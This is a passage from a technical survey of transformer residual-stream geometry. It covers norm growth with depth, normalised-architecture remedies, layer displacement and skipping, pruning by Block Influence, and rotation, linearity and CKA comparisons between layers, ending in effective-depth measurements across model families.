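An update of fixed length changes the direction of a longer vector less, so as norms grow, later layers must make larger updates to have the same effect. Sun and colleagues linked growing norms to deep layers that contribute little, and Franke and colleagues credit them with naming this the "curse of depth".

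Normalisation removes the scale of its input, so a sublayer f satisfies f(ch) = f(h) for any positive constant c. Differentiating both sides shows that the derivative of f at ch is 1/c times its derivative at h, so doubling the length of the stream halves the effect of a given small change on the sublayer's output. The derivative of the whole layer is the identity plus the derivative of f. If the weights stay about the same size while the norm grows, this derivative approaches the identity, and the layer does little more than pass its input along.

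*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* gives two reasons why later layers don't simply write longer updates to compensate:

- Longer outputs require larger weights, and training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights.
- Norms differ between tokens, but normalisation hides the difference. A layer can match the average norm of the stream, but its update will be too weak for tokens with long vectors and too strong for those with short ones.

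The weight-decay reason looks weaker than the one about tokens. Heimersheim and Turner note that training code often exempts normalisation gains from weight decay, so a layer can lengthen its output without penalty by raising the gain on its input. Franke and colleagues think this is the likely source of the large outputs in their GPT model. Raising the gain would not remove the mismatch between tokens, because the gain is the same for every token.

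Growing norms don't prove that late layers lose influence, either. In the table above, layers lose influence when the norm grows as the square root of depth, but keep it when the norm grows exponentially. GPT-2 XL was closer to the exponential case for most of its depth, with layer outputs growing roughly in proportion to the stream. Franke and colleagues reason that a layer able to overwrite a sum of L unit updates would need an output of length √L. If every layer did this, the norm would grow by a factor of √2 per layer and reach 65,536 times its initial value after 32 layers. The measured growth is far smaller, so typical layers adjust the stream rather than overwriting it.

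The better evidence for the curse comes from removing layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* cites several studies in which models lost little performance when researchers skipped deep layers. But it also mentions a more benign explanation, that late layers make small refinements to a nearly complete prediction. Their small updates would then be appropriate, whereas if the norm is suppressing those layers, changing the architecture should improve the model.

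### What the remedies do to the norm

Franke and colleagues describe Sun and colleagues' remedy as multiplying the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. If each update shrinks in the same proportion and stays at right angles to the stream, the squared norm grows by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and after 32 layers the norm is 2.2 instead of 5.7. However, the 32nd layer would turn the vector by only 4.5°, compared with 10° without the scaling. This geometry alone therefore can't explain any benefit to late layers, which would have to come from what the weights learn when norms grow more slowly.

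Another approach is to fix the length of the stream. Loshchilov and colleagues' normalised transformer, nGPT, moves the state part of the way towards each sublayer's output and then rescales the result to length 1, so its norm curve is always flat.

Franke and colleagues' version, anGPT, avoids computing a norm at every step. The old state and the sublayer output are both close to unit length, and the layer mixes them in the proportions 1−α and α. If they are at right angles, the squared length of the mixture is (1−α)² + α². For α = 0.1 this is 0.82, so multiplying by a constant 1.10 restores the length without measuring it. In models with half a billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens, the norm rose with depth in the ordinary GPT, stayed constant in nGPT and rose much less in anGPT. In their experiments, anGPT also trained up to 40% faster than a GPT baseline. It differs from the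 baseline in other ways, including limits on its weights, so norm control may not be responsible for the whole gain.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* lets the norm grow but removes its influence on the layers. The network, called NAG, stores the direction of each residual vector separately from its length. Each update goes through the following steps:

1. Subtract the part of the sublayer's output that lies along the current vector, leaving only the part at right angles.
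2. Rescale what remains to a set fraction of the stream's current length. A learned maximum, α, and a gate m between 0 and 1 that depends on the input determine this fraction.
3. Add the result to the direction, rescale the direction to its fixed length, and record the growth in the separate length variable.

The growth factor is √(1 + α²m²), the formula for right-angle updates with r = αm. An earlier version skipped the subtraction and was unstable, because the outputs pointed mostly along the stream and their gains compounded from layer to layer. At layer l, α starts at 1/√l, which reproduces the square-root growth of equal-length updates when the gate is fully open. Training can then adjust α. At the end of the network, the vector's length multiplies the next-token scores, so a longer vector gives a more confident prediction.

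With 18 layers, the ordinary network's norm was about 120 times larger than NAG's. NAG had a lower training loss at all five depths, from 18 to 40 layers, with the largest advantage in the deepest models. The total angle that a token's vector turned through grew roughly in proportion to depth in NAG but more slowly in the ordinary networks. This supports the view that the ordinary architecture limits the effect of late layers. However, these models use only about 150 million parameters per token, and NAG adds gates and output scaling that could help for reasons unrelated to the norm.

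### Do token norms vary enough to matter?

The average norm rises with depth, but Guda (2026) argues in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* that tokens at the same layer differ very little in norm, so nearly all the variation between them is in direction. The argument relies on the fact that if the d coordinates of a high-dimensional vector are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, its norm is close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large d is. At a width of 4,096, the norm is 64 give or take about 1%, so the vectors lie in a thin shell around the origin.

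Residual coordinates are not independent, though, and anisotropy weakens the effect. For a normally distributed cloud centred on the origin, |h|² has a mean equal to the sum of the eigenvalues and a variance equal to twice the sum of their squares. The standard deviation of the norm is therefore roughly 1/√(2·PR) of its mean, where PR is the participation ratio. This spread is about 1% when PR is 4,096 and about 16% when PR is 20, regardless of the stream's width. A large mean vector shared by all tokens makes the norms more alike.

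Guda reports that norms concentrated in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, found standard deviations that were large before normalisation and grew with depth. Normalisation reduced them by a factor of 10 to 100. The two results may be compatible, because Guda's geometric measurements use only the final token of each prompt, and many of those prompts share a format, while Gupta and colleagues included every token of ordinary text. Guda also expects concentration because every layer normalises its input, but in a pre-normalised model this fixes the norm of only the copy that the sublayer receives.

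The claim that direction matters more than length has better support. Guda intervened on the part of the representation that lies outside a small subspace tied to the predicted token. This part covers more than 99% of the dimensions. Scrambling its direction while keeping its length changed the output in almost every case, but shrinking it did much less damage. One would expect this, since the overall length of the stream does not affect what the sublayers compute.

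Even if a vector's length carries little information, it affects how much later layers can change the vector's direction. An update of length 20 at right angles to a vector of norm 50 turns it by 22°, but the same size of update turns a vector of norm 100 by only 11°. An average norm for the layer would hide this difference, so it helps to also report the spread, such as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

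## Measuring displacement: how far one layer moves a vector

Displacement detects changes that norms miss, such as a pure rotation. Researchers report it in several forms, which can give conflicting results for the same layer. Researchers have used displacement to argue that large models waste much of their depth, and to choose layers to delete.

### Distance, angle and the direction of the update

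Take one token with state h before a layer, update f, and state h′ = h + f after it. The common measures are:

- absolute displacement, |f| = |h′ − h|
- relative displacement, r = |f| / |h|
- cosine similarity between the states, c = h·h′ / (|h| |h′|)
- angular distance, arccos(c)/π, which is 0 for the same direction, 0.5 for a right angle and 1 for opposite directions
- the cosine between update and state, cos θ = f·h / (|f| |h|)

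The first four also work for states several layers apart, with the sum of the updates in between taking the place of f. For a single layer, r and θ determine the cosine between the states:

c = (1 + r cos θ) / √(1 + 2r cos θ + r²).

The denominator is the growth factor from the previous section. The following updates all have a relative displacement of 0.3:

| Angle between update and state | Growth factor | Cosine between states | Turn |
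|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.30 | 1.000 | 0° |
| 60° | 1.18 | 0.975 | 12.7° |
| 90° | 1.04 | 0.958 | 16.7° |
| 120° | 0.89 | 0.956 | 17.0° |
| 180° | 0.70 | 1.000 | 0° |

An update along the state, or directly against it, changes only the length, so the cosine between the old and new states stays at 1. The cosine also changes little for small turns. For an update at right angles to the state, it falls below 1 by about r²/2, so raising r from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers it only from 0.995 to 0.958. The angle grows from 5.7° to 16.7°, which is much easier to see on a plot.

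Csordás and colleagues infer what a layer does from the cosine between its update and the state. They take a positive value to mean that the layer strengthens features already in the stream, a negative value that it erases them, and zero that it writes something new. They point out that this reading can fail. An update that removes 0.2 of a unit state and adds a new component of length 0.5 has a cosine of −0.37, so it looks like erasure although most of it is new. Features may also overlap or change in opposite directions. If a state (1, 1) holds two features equally, the update (−0.3, 0.3) has a cosine of zero, but it only weakens one feature and strengthens the other.

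The comparison has to use the state before the layer, because the state after it already contains the update. With r = 0.3, even an update orthogonal to the earlier state would have a cosine of 0.29 with the later one.

### New updates can leave the direction almost unchanged

Take the right-angle updates of length 1 from the previous section again, this time with a negligible starting vector, so that the state has length √l after l updates. The next update adds nothing to the product h(l)·h(l+1), which is therefore l, and the cosine between successive states is

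l / (√l · √(l+1)) = √(l/(l+1)).

| Updates so far (l) | Relative displacement of the next update | Cosine between states | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 26.6° |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 14.0° |
| 31 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 10.2° |

Every layer here adds something entirely new, and all the updates are the same size. A reader who looked only at the cosines could still conclude that the last layers do almost nothing, so a high cosine between successive states is no evidence that a layer is idle.

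Gahtan and colleagues derived the equivalent result for CKA, a similarity between whole sets of activations. They also measured effective depth, as a fraction of the number of layers, in untrained models with random weights. It differed from the value for the trained versions by at most 0.018, so much of the similarity between layers exists before training.

In real models, however, layers partly repeat one another's directions. Gahtan and colleagues recalculated their expected value using each model's measured update sizes and starting state, while still assuming that the updates were unrelated. All sixteen models passed through fewer distinguishable states than this calculation predicted, and correlations between the updates accounted for the shortfall. Measuring this overlap requires comparing the updates themselves, because the cosine between successive states is high whether or not the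 updates overlap.

### Subtracting the mean before taking cosines

A shared mean raises the cosine between layers just as it does between tokens. Suppose every state is the sum of a common vector of length 10 and a token-specific vector of length 1 at right angles to it. If a layer replaces the token-specific vector with a new one of the same length, at right angles to both, the cosine between the states before and after the layer is 100/101, or 0.99. After subtracting the common vector, the cosine is 0. Csordás and colleagues found raw cosines close to 1 between many neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B and attributed them to anisotropy.

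In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) subtracted each layer's mean vector before measuring the cosine similarity between adjacent layers over 10 million tokens, mainly in Pythia models. Even after centring, adjacent states were fairly similar, and more so in larger models. They say they centred because the norm grows with depth, which their measurements confirm. Removing the shared component is a better reason, since cosine similarity already divides by both lengths and growth alone can't affect it.

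The same study shows how much can change between similar vectors. Lawson and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, on the states of all layers together. For any one token, features were often active at only a single layer, although the researchers had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. The method may explain part of this, because the autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the largest features (32 in the main runs), so a feature can drop out because others have become larger.

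Centring removes any shift that a layer applies equally to every token, so such a shift on its own leaves the centred cosine at 1, however large it is. Centred cosines are therefore best reported together with the displacement of the mean.

### The drop near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues made the best-known measurements of relative displacement. They studied Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion, mostly on ten school mathematics problems. They measured relative displacement for whole layers, and separately for the attention and feed-forward outputs.

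In Llama 3.1 70B, relative displacement stayed fairly even until the sharp mid-network drop described in the first section, then rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. The other two Llama models followed a similar pattern. In Qwen 3, the later layers' contributions shrank less, especially in the 14-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter model appeared to use all its layers, with the early ones mattering less than the late ones.

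Relative displacement can fall even as the updates get longer. Fernando and Guitchounts measured absolute displacement in Llama 3.1 8B and found that it was roughly constant in the early layers and rose later, most steeply in the last third. They describe the stream as accelerating. Csordás and colleagues found that later layers of the same model contribute less. The two studies used different texts and tokens, but their results would be compatible even without that difference, because the stream can lengthen faster than the updates do. Fernando and Guitchounts also found that successive states became more similar in direction with depth, as expected if the updates were shrinking relative to the stream.

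The cosine between update and state changed at about the same place. In Llama 3.1 70B it was near zero in the first layer, which Csordás and colleagues take as a sign that this layer mainly brings in context from neighbouring tokens. The cosine was then mostly positive for a short stretch and mostly negative until the middle of the network, where it abruptly turned positive. They interpret this as the model switching from erasing features to strengthening them. A positive cosine means that part of the update only lengthens the state, so the later layers rotate the state less than their relative displacement suggests.

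Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the measurement on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to produce long chains of reasoning. In 35 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, the cosine turned positive between 56% and 75% of the way through the network; in the other, it turned positive at 43%. Neither model size nor reasoning training moved the transition much.

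### Skipping layers

To see whether later layers build on earlier ones, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice. The first run was normal. In the second they skipped layer s by passing its input unchanged to the next layer. For every later layer l, they then computed the relative change in its update,

|f(l) − f*(l)| / |f(l)|,

where f*(l) is the update in the second run. They took the maximum over tokens and prompts, because a model might need some layers only occasionally.

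In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half had a much larger effect on later updates than skipping one in the second half. But skipping a late layer changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one.

In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen token and measured the effects only on later tokens. Layers in the second half now had almost no effect on later computation, apart from a few at the very top. They also affected later predictions much less than layers in the first half did.

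Csordás and colleagues also applied the model's read-out to the intermediate states, a technique called the logit lens. From around the middle of the network, the resulting predictions moved closer to the model's final predictions and shared more of their top five tokens. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token and does not compute intermediate results that later tokens can use.

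Two further experiments led them to doubt that models use extra depth for more complex computation:

- Harder mathematics problems and questions with more reasoning steps did not shift the influential layers deeper. This test used 20 examples per difficulty level.
- They trained linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the 14-billion model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the deeper model spread similar work over more and smaller steps. They tested only this one pair of models.

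Qwen 3 32B was again an exception. Its early layers seemed to work independently and accumulate information until about layer 40, after which the model combined information across tokens, mostly in a single layer.

Some of the decline with depth is unavoidable, because an update at one token can affect later tokens only through attention in higher layers, and layer 70 of an 80-layer model has far fewer layers above it than layer 10. This would produce a gradual decline, not a sharp drop in the middle. The small relative displacement of the later layers more likely causes the drop, since removing a small update from a long vector barely changes the next sublayer's input. The skipping results are therefore not fully independent of the displacement curve.

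### Do later layers only refine the prediction?

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the most serious challenge to the idea that late layers add little. The study removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When the models were scored by the probabilities they gave to the answers, performance fell mainly when the earliest layers were removed. When the models had to write out an answer, removing middle and late layers also reduced performance substantially. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing certain layers, including 6, 23 and 35, greatly reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases.

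Csordás and colleagues' results suggest a partial reply. They found that late layers matter for the current prediction. A written solution consists of many predictions, each dependent on the tokens before it, so slightly worse predictions could ruin a long solution without changing which of four options gets the highest score. Late layers could then be refining predictions and still be essential for reasoning. But it would be hard to call them wasteful, as Csordás and colleagues do when they discuss how much capacity models use to match probabilities.

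Their claim about difficult problems has been challenged separately by Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*. Models read short stories about families and had to combine between 2 and 10 relationships to say how two people were related. The answer was always a single token. In several of the largest models tested, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers began to appear in the read-out several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Most smaller models showed little difference.

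Hu and colleagues had compared three benchmarks and, like Csordás and colleagues, found no consistent effect of difficulty. Curth and colleagues suspect that those benchmarks define difficulty too loosely and that averaging over many answer tokens hides the effect. The criticism is reasonable because most tokens in a written solution are easy to predict even when the problem is hard. But they describe their own evidence from pretrained models as limited, and some of it also fits the refinement account. In almost all the models, the total probability of family words fell in the last layers, so those layers were adjusting a distribution that had already formed.

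It is also unclear whether there is one transition or several. Csordás and colleagues saw the drop in displacement, the change of sign and the change in the read-out at about the same depth. Hu and colleagues place the change of sign at layer 46 of 64 for Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, but the read-out's divergence from the final prediction fell below half its maximum only at layer 57. This second measure depends on an arbitrary threshold and can be unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, it gave layer 1 on one benchmark and layers 20 and 24 on the other two.

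The pattern also appears outside text models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined 26 protein models, which learn from amino-acid sequences or protein structures. Useful computation was often concentrated in some layers, while the rest mainly made small refinements. This held for several training objectives, so next-token prediction is probably not the only cause.

### Choosing layers to remove

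Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, turned the cosine between successive states into a rule for pruning, which makes a model smaller by deleting parts of it. They define the Block Influence of a layer as

BI(l) = 1 − average of cos(h(l), h(l+1)),

where the average runs over the tokens of a set of sample texts. The method ranks all layers by this score and deletes the lowest. In their tests it did better than earlier and more complicated pruning methods.

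*Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) reports that the most redundant of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers by this measure were roughly 21 to 29. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) lists layers 25, 27 and 26 as the first to be removed, in that order. Cutting twelve layers removes layers 19 to 30 but keeps the last layer.

The reference case predicts a preference for late layers even when no layer is redundant. With new updates of equal length, Block Influence falls from 0.29 at l = 1 to 0.016 at l = 31. The score also ignores changes in length. A layer that doubled every vector would have a Block Influence of 0, but deleting it would halve the stream's length, so later updates would turn the stream about twice as far.

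Gromov and colleagues (2024) used angular distance to find a run of consecutive layers that changes the state's direction very little. According to Csordás and colleagues, Gromov's group found that removing half of a model's layers had little effect on its MMLU performance but a larger effect on mathematics. Song and colleagues' results suggest that even the MMLU finding may depend on how the test is scored.

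Other methods also use the model's output. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* describes SLEB, which scores layers by their effect on the predictions and recalculates the scores after each deletion. Shortened-LLaMA measures how much worse the model predicts text without a given layer. Both methods take more computation than Block Influence, but they test what matters for pruning, which is how removing a layer affects the output. Block Influence is still useful as a quick first ranking, and Gahtan and colleagues found that it chose layers better than a local version of their own effective-depth measure.

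### Path length and the correctness of answers

Over many layers, a state can travel much farther than the distance between its start and its end. The path length is the sum of the lengths of the displacements, P = Σ|f(l)|, and the net displacement is N = |h(L) − h(0)|, where L is the number of layers. The ratio N/P is 1 for a straight path and 0 for one that returns to its starting point.

The ratio can be low even if no layer reverses another layer's update. With 32 updates of length 1, all at right angles to one another, P is 32 and N is √32, so the ratio is only 0.18. Angles behave similarly. From the first of these updates to the last, the turns between successive states add up to about 526°, but the angle between the first and last states is only 80°.

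*Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (2024) uses the path to estimate whether a model's answer is correct without examining the answer itself. It computes the average change in position and the average change in angle between adjacent layers. It then divides each by the corresponding change from the first state to the last, because a path whose ends lie far apart will naturally be longer. With Euclidean distances, the position score is

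(P/L) / N,

or 1/L divided by the straightness ratio N/P. For 32 layers it would be 0.03 for a straight path and 0.18 for the right-angle updates. The score therefore responds to how indirectly the state moves, not to how far it ends up from its starting point.

Correct and incorrect answers may also differ in topic, length and difficulty, any of which could affect the path. A fairer test would compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question.

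Path length also gives more weight to layers with larger updates. If updates grow by 4.5% per layer, as the norm does in GPT-2 XL, the last 10 of 48 layers contribute about 40% of the total length. Unusual behaviour near the output can then dominate the position score. Turning angles are less affected, because they depend on an update's size relative to the stream.

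## Comparing all the activations of two layers at once

Displacement measures how far each token moves separately, so it can't show whether tokens have kept their positions relative to one another. If a layer moves every token by 2 units, the average displacement is 2 regardless of direction. The distances between tokens stay the same if they all move in the same direction, but tokens that were close together may end up far apart if each moves in its own random direction.

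Researchers compare two layers using their activation matrices, X and Y, whose rows hold the same tokens in the same order. An orthogonal Procrustes fit finds the rotation that best maps X onto Y. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the tokens are arranged relative to one another in X and Y, regardless of how either set of activations is rotated.

### Fitting a rotation

The fit takes four steps:

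1. Subtract each matrix's mean row, which removes any shift common to all tokens.
2. Compute XᵀY, a d × d matrix that records how each coordinate before the layer varies with each coordinate after it.
3. Take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal.
4. Form the rotation R = UVᵀ.

To see why this works, write ‖X‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X. The squared distance between the rotated cloud and Y is

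‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY).

Only the last term depends on R, and UVᵀ gives the trace its largest possible value, S, which is the sum of the singular values. (R may include a reflection, but researchers usually call it a rotation anyway.)

Oskin uses the fit to divide the change between two layers into a rotated part and a new part. He defines the two shares in words, and the natural formulas are:

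- captured by rotation = 1 − ‖XR − Y‖² / ‖X − Y‖²
- new content = 1 − S² / (‖X‖² ‖Y‖²)

The captured share is a fraction of the change, while new content is a fraction of the resulting state, so the two needn't add up to 1. A low captured share doesn't prove that a layer added new content. If a layer doubles every vector, for example, the best rotation leaves the vectors unchanged, so the captured share is zero, but the new content is zero too.

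Fitting the rotation requires many tokens because a rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free angles. With fewer tokens than dimensions, the fitted rotation can bring even unrelated random clouds of points close together, so it is safer to fit the rotation on some texts and test it on others.

### Whether the prediction is rotated into place or added

In the middle of a network, the residual stream points mostly in directions that don't affect the read-out, but at the end it has to point towards the predicted token. The layers could rotate existing content onto the read-out's directions or add new content there. Decoding the states can't distinguish between these, because both could produce the same final state.

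Oskin trained nine 12-layer models of the GPT-2 small class that differed only in their random seed, and averaged the results over the five that were usable. Over layers 8 to 11, where most predictions settled, the best rotation captured 0.38 of the change, 64% of the resulting state was new content, and the norm grew by the factor of 1.74 mentioned earlier. Oskin concludes that the model adds the answer rather than turning existing content into it.

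If the layers had only added content at right angles to the existing state, the old content would make up 1/1.74², or 33%, of the final squared length, and new content would make up the other 67%. That is close to Oskin's measured 64%, if his figure also refers to squared length. The last few feed-forward layers contributed almost all of the predicted token's score, with about a third coming from the final layer.

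Rotation also explained little over layers 1 to 6, where it captured 0.33 of the change and 81% of the resulting state was new. Oskin also fitted a separate rotation for each of 44 common token types, in case rotation described some of them well. Even the best candidates, mostly function words and punctuation, averaged only 0.20.

As a control, Oskin inserted a fixed rotation between two layers, and the fit captured 1.00 of it, so the method detects a rotation that acts alone. But in models trained with a quarter-turn built into the middle, the fit across the whole transition captured only about 0.38. A low value therefore doesn't rule out that the states rotate while the layers add to them.

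Oskin did find a rotation of this kind. A set of directions representing concepts turned by about 29° from one layer to the next. A rotation fitted only to the token states predicted the directions' new positions with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that they had not moved. The rotation explained about 70% of the variance that the no-movement assumption left unexplained. Oskin places this turning in the part of the space that the read-out ignores. His statement that the network doesn't perform rotations at any depth is therefore too strong, but the evidence supports the narrower claim that rotation isn't how the answer reaches the read-out.

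The size of a fitted rotation should also be compared with the size expected by chance. Measured as ‖R − I‖, where I is the identity matrix, a 29° turn in 768 dimensions has a size of 13.9. Two unrelated rotations would differ by about √(2d), or 39 for d = 768. In *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth*, Bhattacharya and Kolli (2026) split each transition between layers in six instruction-tuned models into a rotation and a remainder. According to Oskin, they warn that their rotation sizes may be close to this chance level. The remainder was largest at the final transition, which is consistent with an addition late in the network.

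Rotation can also be studied through a layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Fernando and Guitchounts computed Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026). According to Oskin's summary of their results, rotation dominates in early layers, while later layers come closer to pure stretching. However, the Jacobian can differ from the linear map that best fits the whole cloud of activations. In Oskin's models, the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.44.

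Fitting each pair of layers separately may also give inconsistent rotations. Rotating from layer 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 3 may not give the same result as the best direct rotation from 1 to 3. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) avoids this with generalised Procrustes analysis, which rotates each layer onto a shared template. The best template is the average of the layers' rotated activations, and the method minimises the total mismatch between all pairs of layers.

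### Near-linear maps between adjacent layers

Rotation is only one of the ways a cloud can change. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) fits a series of increasingly flexible maps: a shift of the mean, a rotation with one overall scale, a rotation with a separate scale for each axis, any linear map, and a small neural network. The study credits each map only with the variation that the simpler ones leave unexplained. It uses these maps to analyse the effects of prompting, but the same series also works for comparing two layers.

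Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, tested general linear maps. They centred the activations of adjacent layers, scaled each matrix to ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, and computed

linearity score = 1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²,

where the minimum is over all d × d matrices A. They describe the result as a Procrustes similarity, but A can stretch and mix directions as well as rotate them. The score was about 0.99 in decoder models from families including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM.

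Much of this follows from the residual connection. Since the new state is the old state plus an update, A can copy the old state and leave out the update. If the update is uncorrelated with the state and r times as large, copying alone gives a score of 1/(1+r²). For r = 0.1 this is 0.99, even if the update is completely non-linear. For r = 0.3 it is 0.92, so a score of 0.99 with updates this large would show that a linear map can partly predict the update.

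The score fell considerably when Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the old state and tried to predict only the update, so they caution that the layers are less linear than they first appear. In OPT-1.3B, the errors in some layers also had a long tail, so a few tokens may change in strongly non-linear ways that the average doesn't show. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) applies the same score to models that take images as well as text, both with and without the residual part.

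In one training experiment, Razzhigaev and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the states of neighbouring layers towards the same direction, but the updates became less linear. Average performance on the SuperGLUE language tests rose from 43.3 to 46.1 for a model with 650 million parameters. The researchers suggest that the model compensated for having more similar states by processing them less linearly, though they didn't test this explanation.

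### Comparing similarities between tokens with CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing how the tokens relate to one another in each layer. After centring, XXᵀ is a table of the dot products between all pairs of tokens. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the tables of the two layers, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it, with each table treated as one long vector. In its linear version it equals

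CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

CKA lies between 0 and 1. For any rotation Q, the table of XQ is XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, the same as the table of X, so the CKA between X and XQ is exactly 1. Multiplying all activations by a constant doesn't change CKA either, because it multiplies every entry of the table by the same factor, which cancels in the cosine.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted to compare different networks, in which the choice of coordinates is largely arbitrary. They still rejected similarity indexes that are unchanged by every invertible linear map. When there are no more samples than dimensions, such an index gives the same result for any two sets of activations of full rank. It also discards the relative variance along different directions, which carries information because networks trained from different random weights tend to share their directions of largest variance.

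Ignoring rotation is harder to justify when the two layers belong to the same model, because all its layers read from and write to one residual stream, and the read-out uses fixed directions. A CKA of 1 means that the tokens have kept their arrangement relative to one another, but if the vectors have been rotated, later layers might respond to them quite differently.

The elliptical cloud from the first section, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, shows how the measures differ:

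| Effect of the layer | Captured by rotation | New content | Linearity score | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubling | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretching the ellipse into a circle | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Adding an unrelated cloud of the same size and shape | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Stretching an ellipse into a circle is reversible, so it loses no information, but it lowers CKA. When a layer stretches a cloud to make all its variances equal, the CKA between the old and new clouds is √(PR/d), where PR is the participation ratio of the old cloud and d is the width. For a participation ratio of 20 and a width of 4,096, CKA is only 0.07. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) also notes that unequal scaling and duplicated or redundant features affect CKA, so a low value doesn't prove that two layers represent different things.

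Small samples instead inflate CKA. For two unrelated round clouds of n points in d dimensions, the expected CKA is about d/(n+d) rather than 0. With 10,000 samples and a width of 1,024, this gives 0.093, the value Gahtan and colleagues measured on random data. With 500 samples and a width of 4,096, it would be 0.89. Corrected versions of CKA exist, but using them made little difference in their study of real models because they had more samples than dimensions.

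### Effective depth

Gahtan and colleagues combine the CKA values of all pairs of layers into a single number. They first average the CKA over all pairs that are k layers apart and call the result ρ(k). In a model with L layers, the effective depth is then

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. The weight 1 − k/L reflects the number of pairs at each distance, since there are L − 1 pairs of neighbours but only one pair made up of the first and last layers. The formula is therefore simpler than it looks. If one writes the CKA values in an L × L table, including the ones on the diagonal, D is 1 divided by the average entry. It equals L if different layers have nothing in common, and 1 if they are all the same up to rotation and scale.

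The reference value assumes that every layer adds an update with the same covariance matrix S, uncorrelated with all the others, to an empty stream. After i updates the state's covariance is iS, and for i < j the covariance between states i and j is also iS. Their CKA is therefore

i²‖S‖² / (i‖S‖ · j‖S‖) = i/j.

For example, the states after 8 and 16 updates have a CKA of 0.5. The whole table sums to L(L+1)/2, so the average entry is (L+1)/(2L) and the effective depth is 2L/(L+1), which is 1.94 at 32 layers. The reference stays below 2 at any depth because every state contains all the earlier updates.

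Fifteen of the sixteen models fell below this reference:

| Family | Models | Layers | Effective depth | Compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 5 | 24–64 | 1.08–1.34 | 32–44% below |
| OLMo-2 | 3 | 16–40 | 1.12–1.18 | 40–41% below |
| Pythia | 5 | 6–24 | 1.23–1.46 | 23–28% below |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 32 | 1.47 | 24% below |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 32 | 1.54 | 21% below |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 48 | 2.30 | 18% above |

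An effective depth of 1.15 corresponds to an average CKA of 0.87. Gemma's exceptional value depends on its very long first-token activations. Models from the same family tend to have similar gaps, whatever their size. How the gap changes during training varies more. In OLMo-2 the gap was already about 40% early in training and stayed there, while in Pythia-1.4B it shrank from 44% to 26% between 2 billion and 300 billion tokens.

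### Correlated updates

Gahtan and colleagues replaced the reference's equal updates with uncorrelated updates of the sizes measured in each model. This widened the gap between the reference and the measured value in most models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reference rose from 1.94 to about 2.5 because growing updates make later states less similar to earlier ones. The measured value is 1.48. Including the starting state changed little. The measured values for all sixteen models, including Gemma, were between 17% and 77% below these references.

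They then added the measured similarity between updates. The reference for Llama fell to about 1.06, and all sixteen models were now above their references, by 3% to 89%. Correlated updates are therefore more than enough to explain the gap. The calculation probably overshoots because it uses only the updates' sizes and average CKA. For example, an update and its exact opposite have a CKA of 1, but they cancel when added.

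Updates from neighbouring layers are also similar when compared directly, with an average CKA of 0.60 to 0.85 in six models. Since CKA ignores rotation, this means the layers arrange the tokens in similar ways, though they may write in different directions.

### What effective depth does not measure

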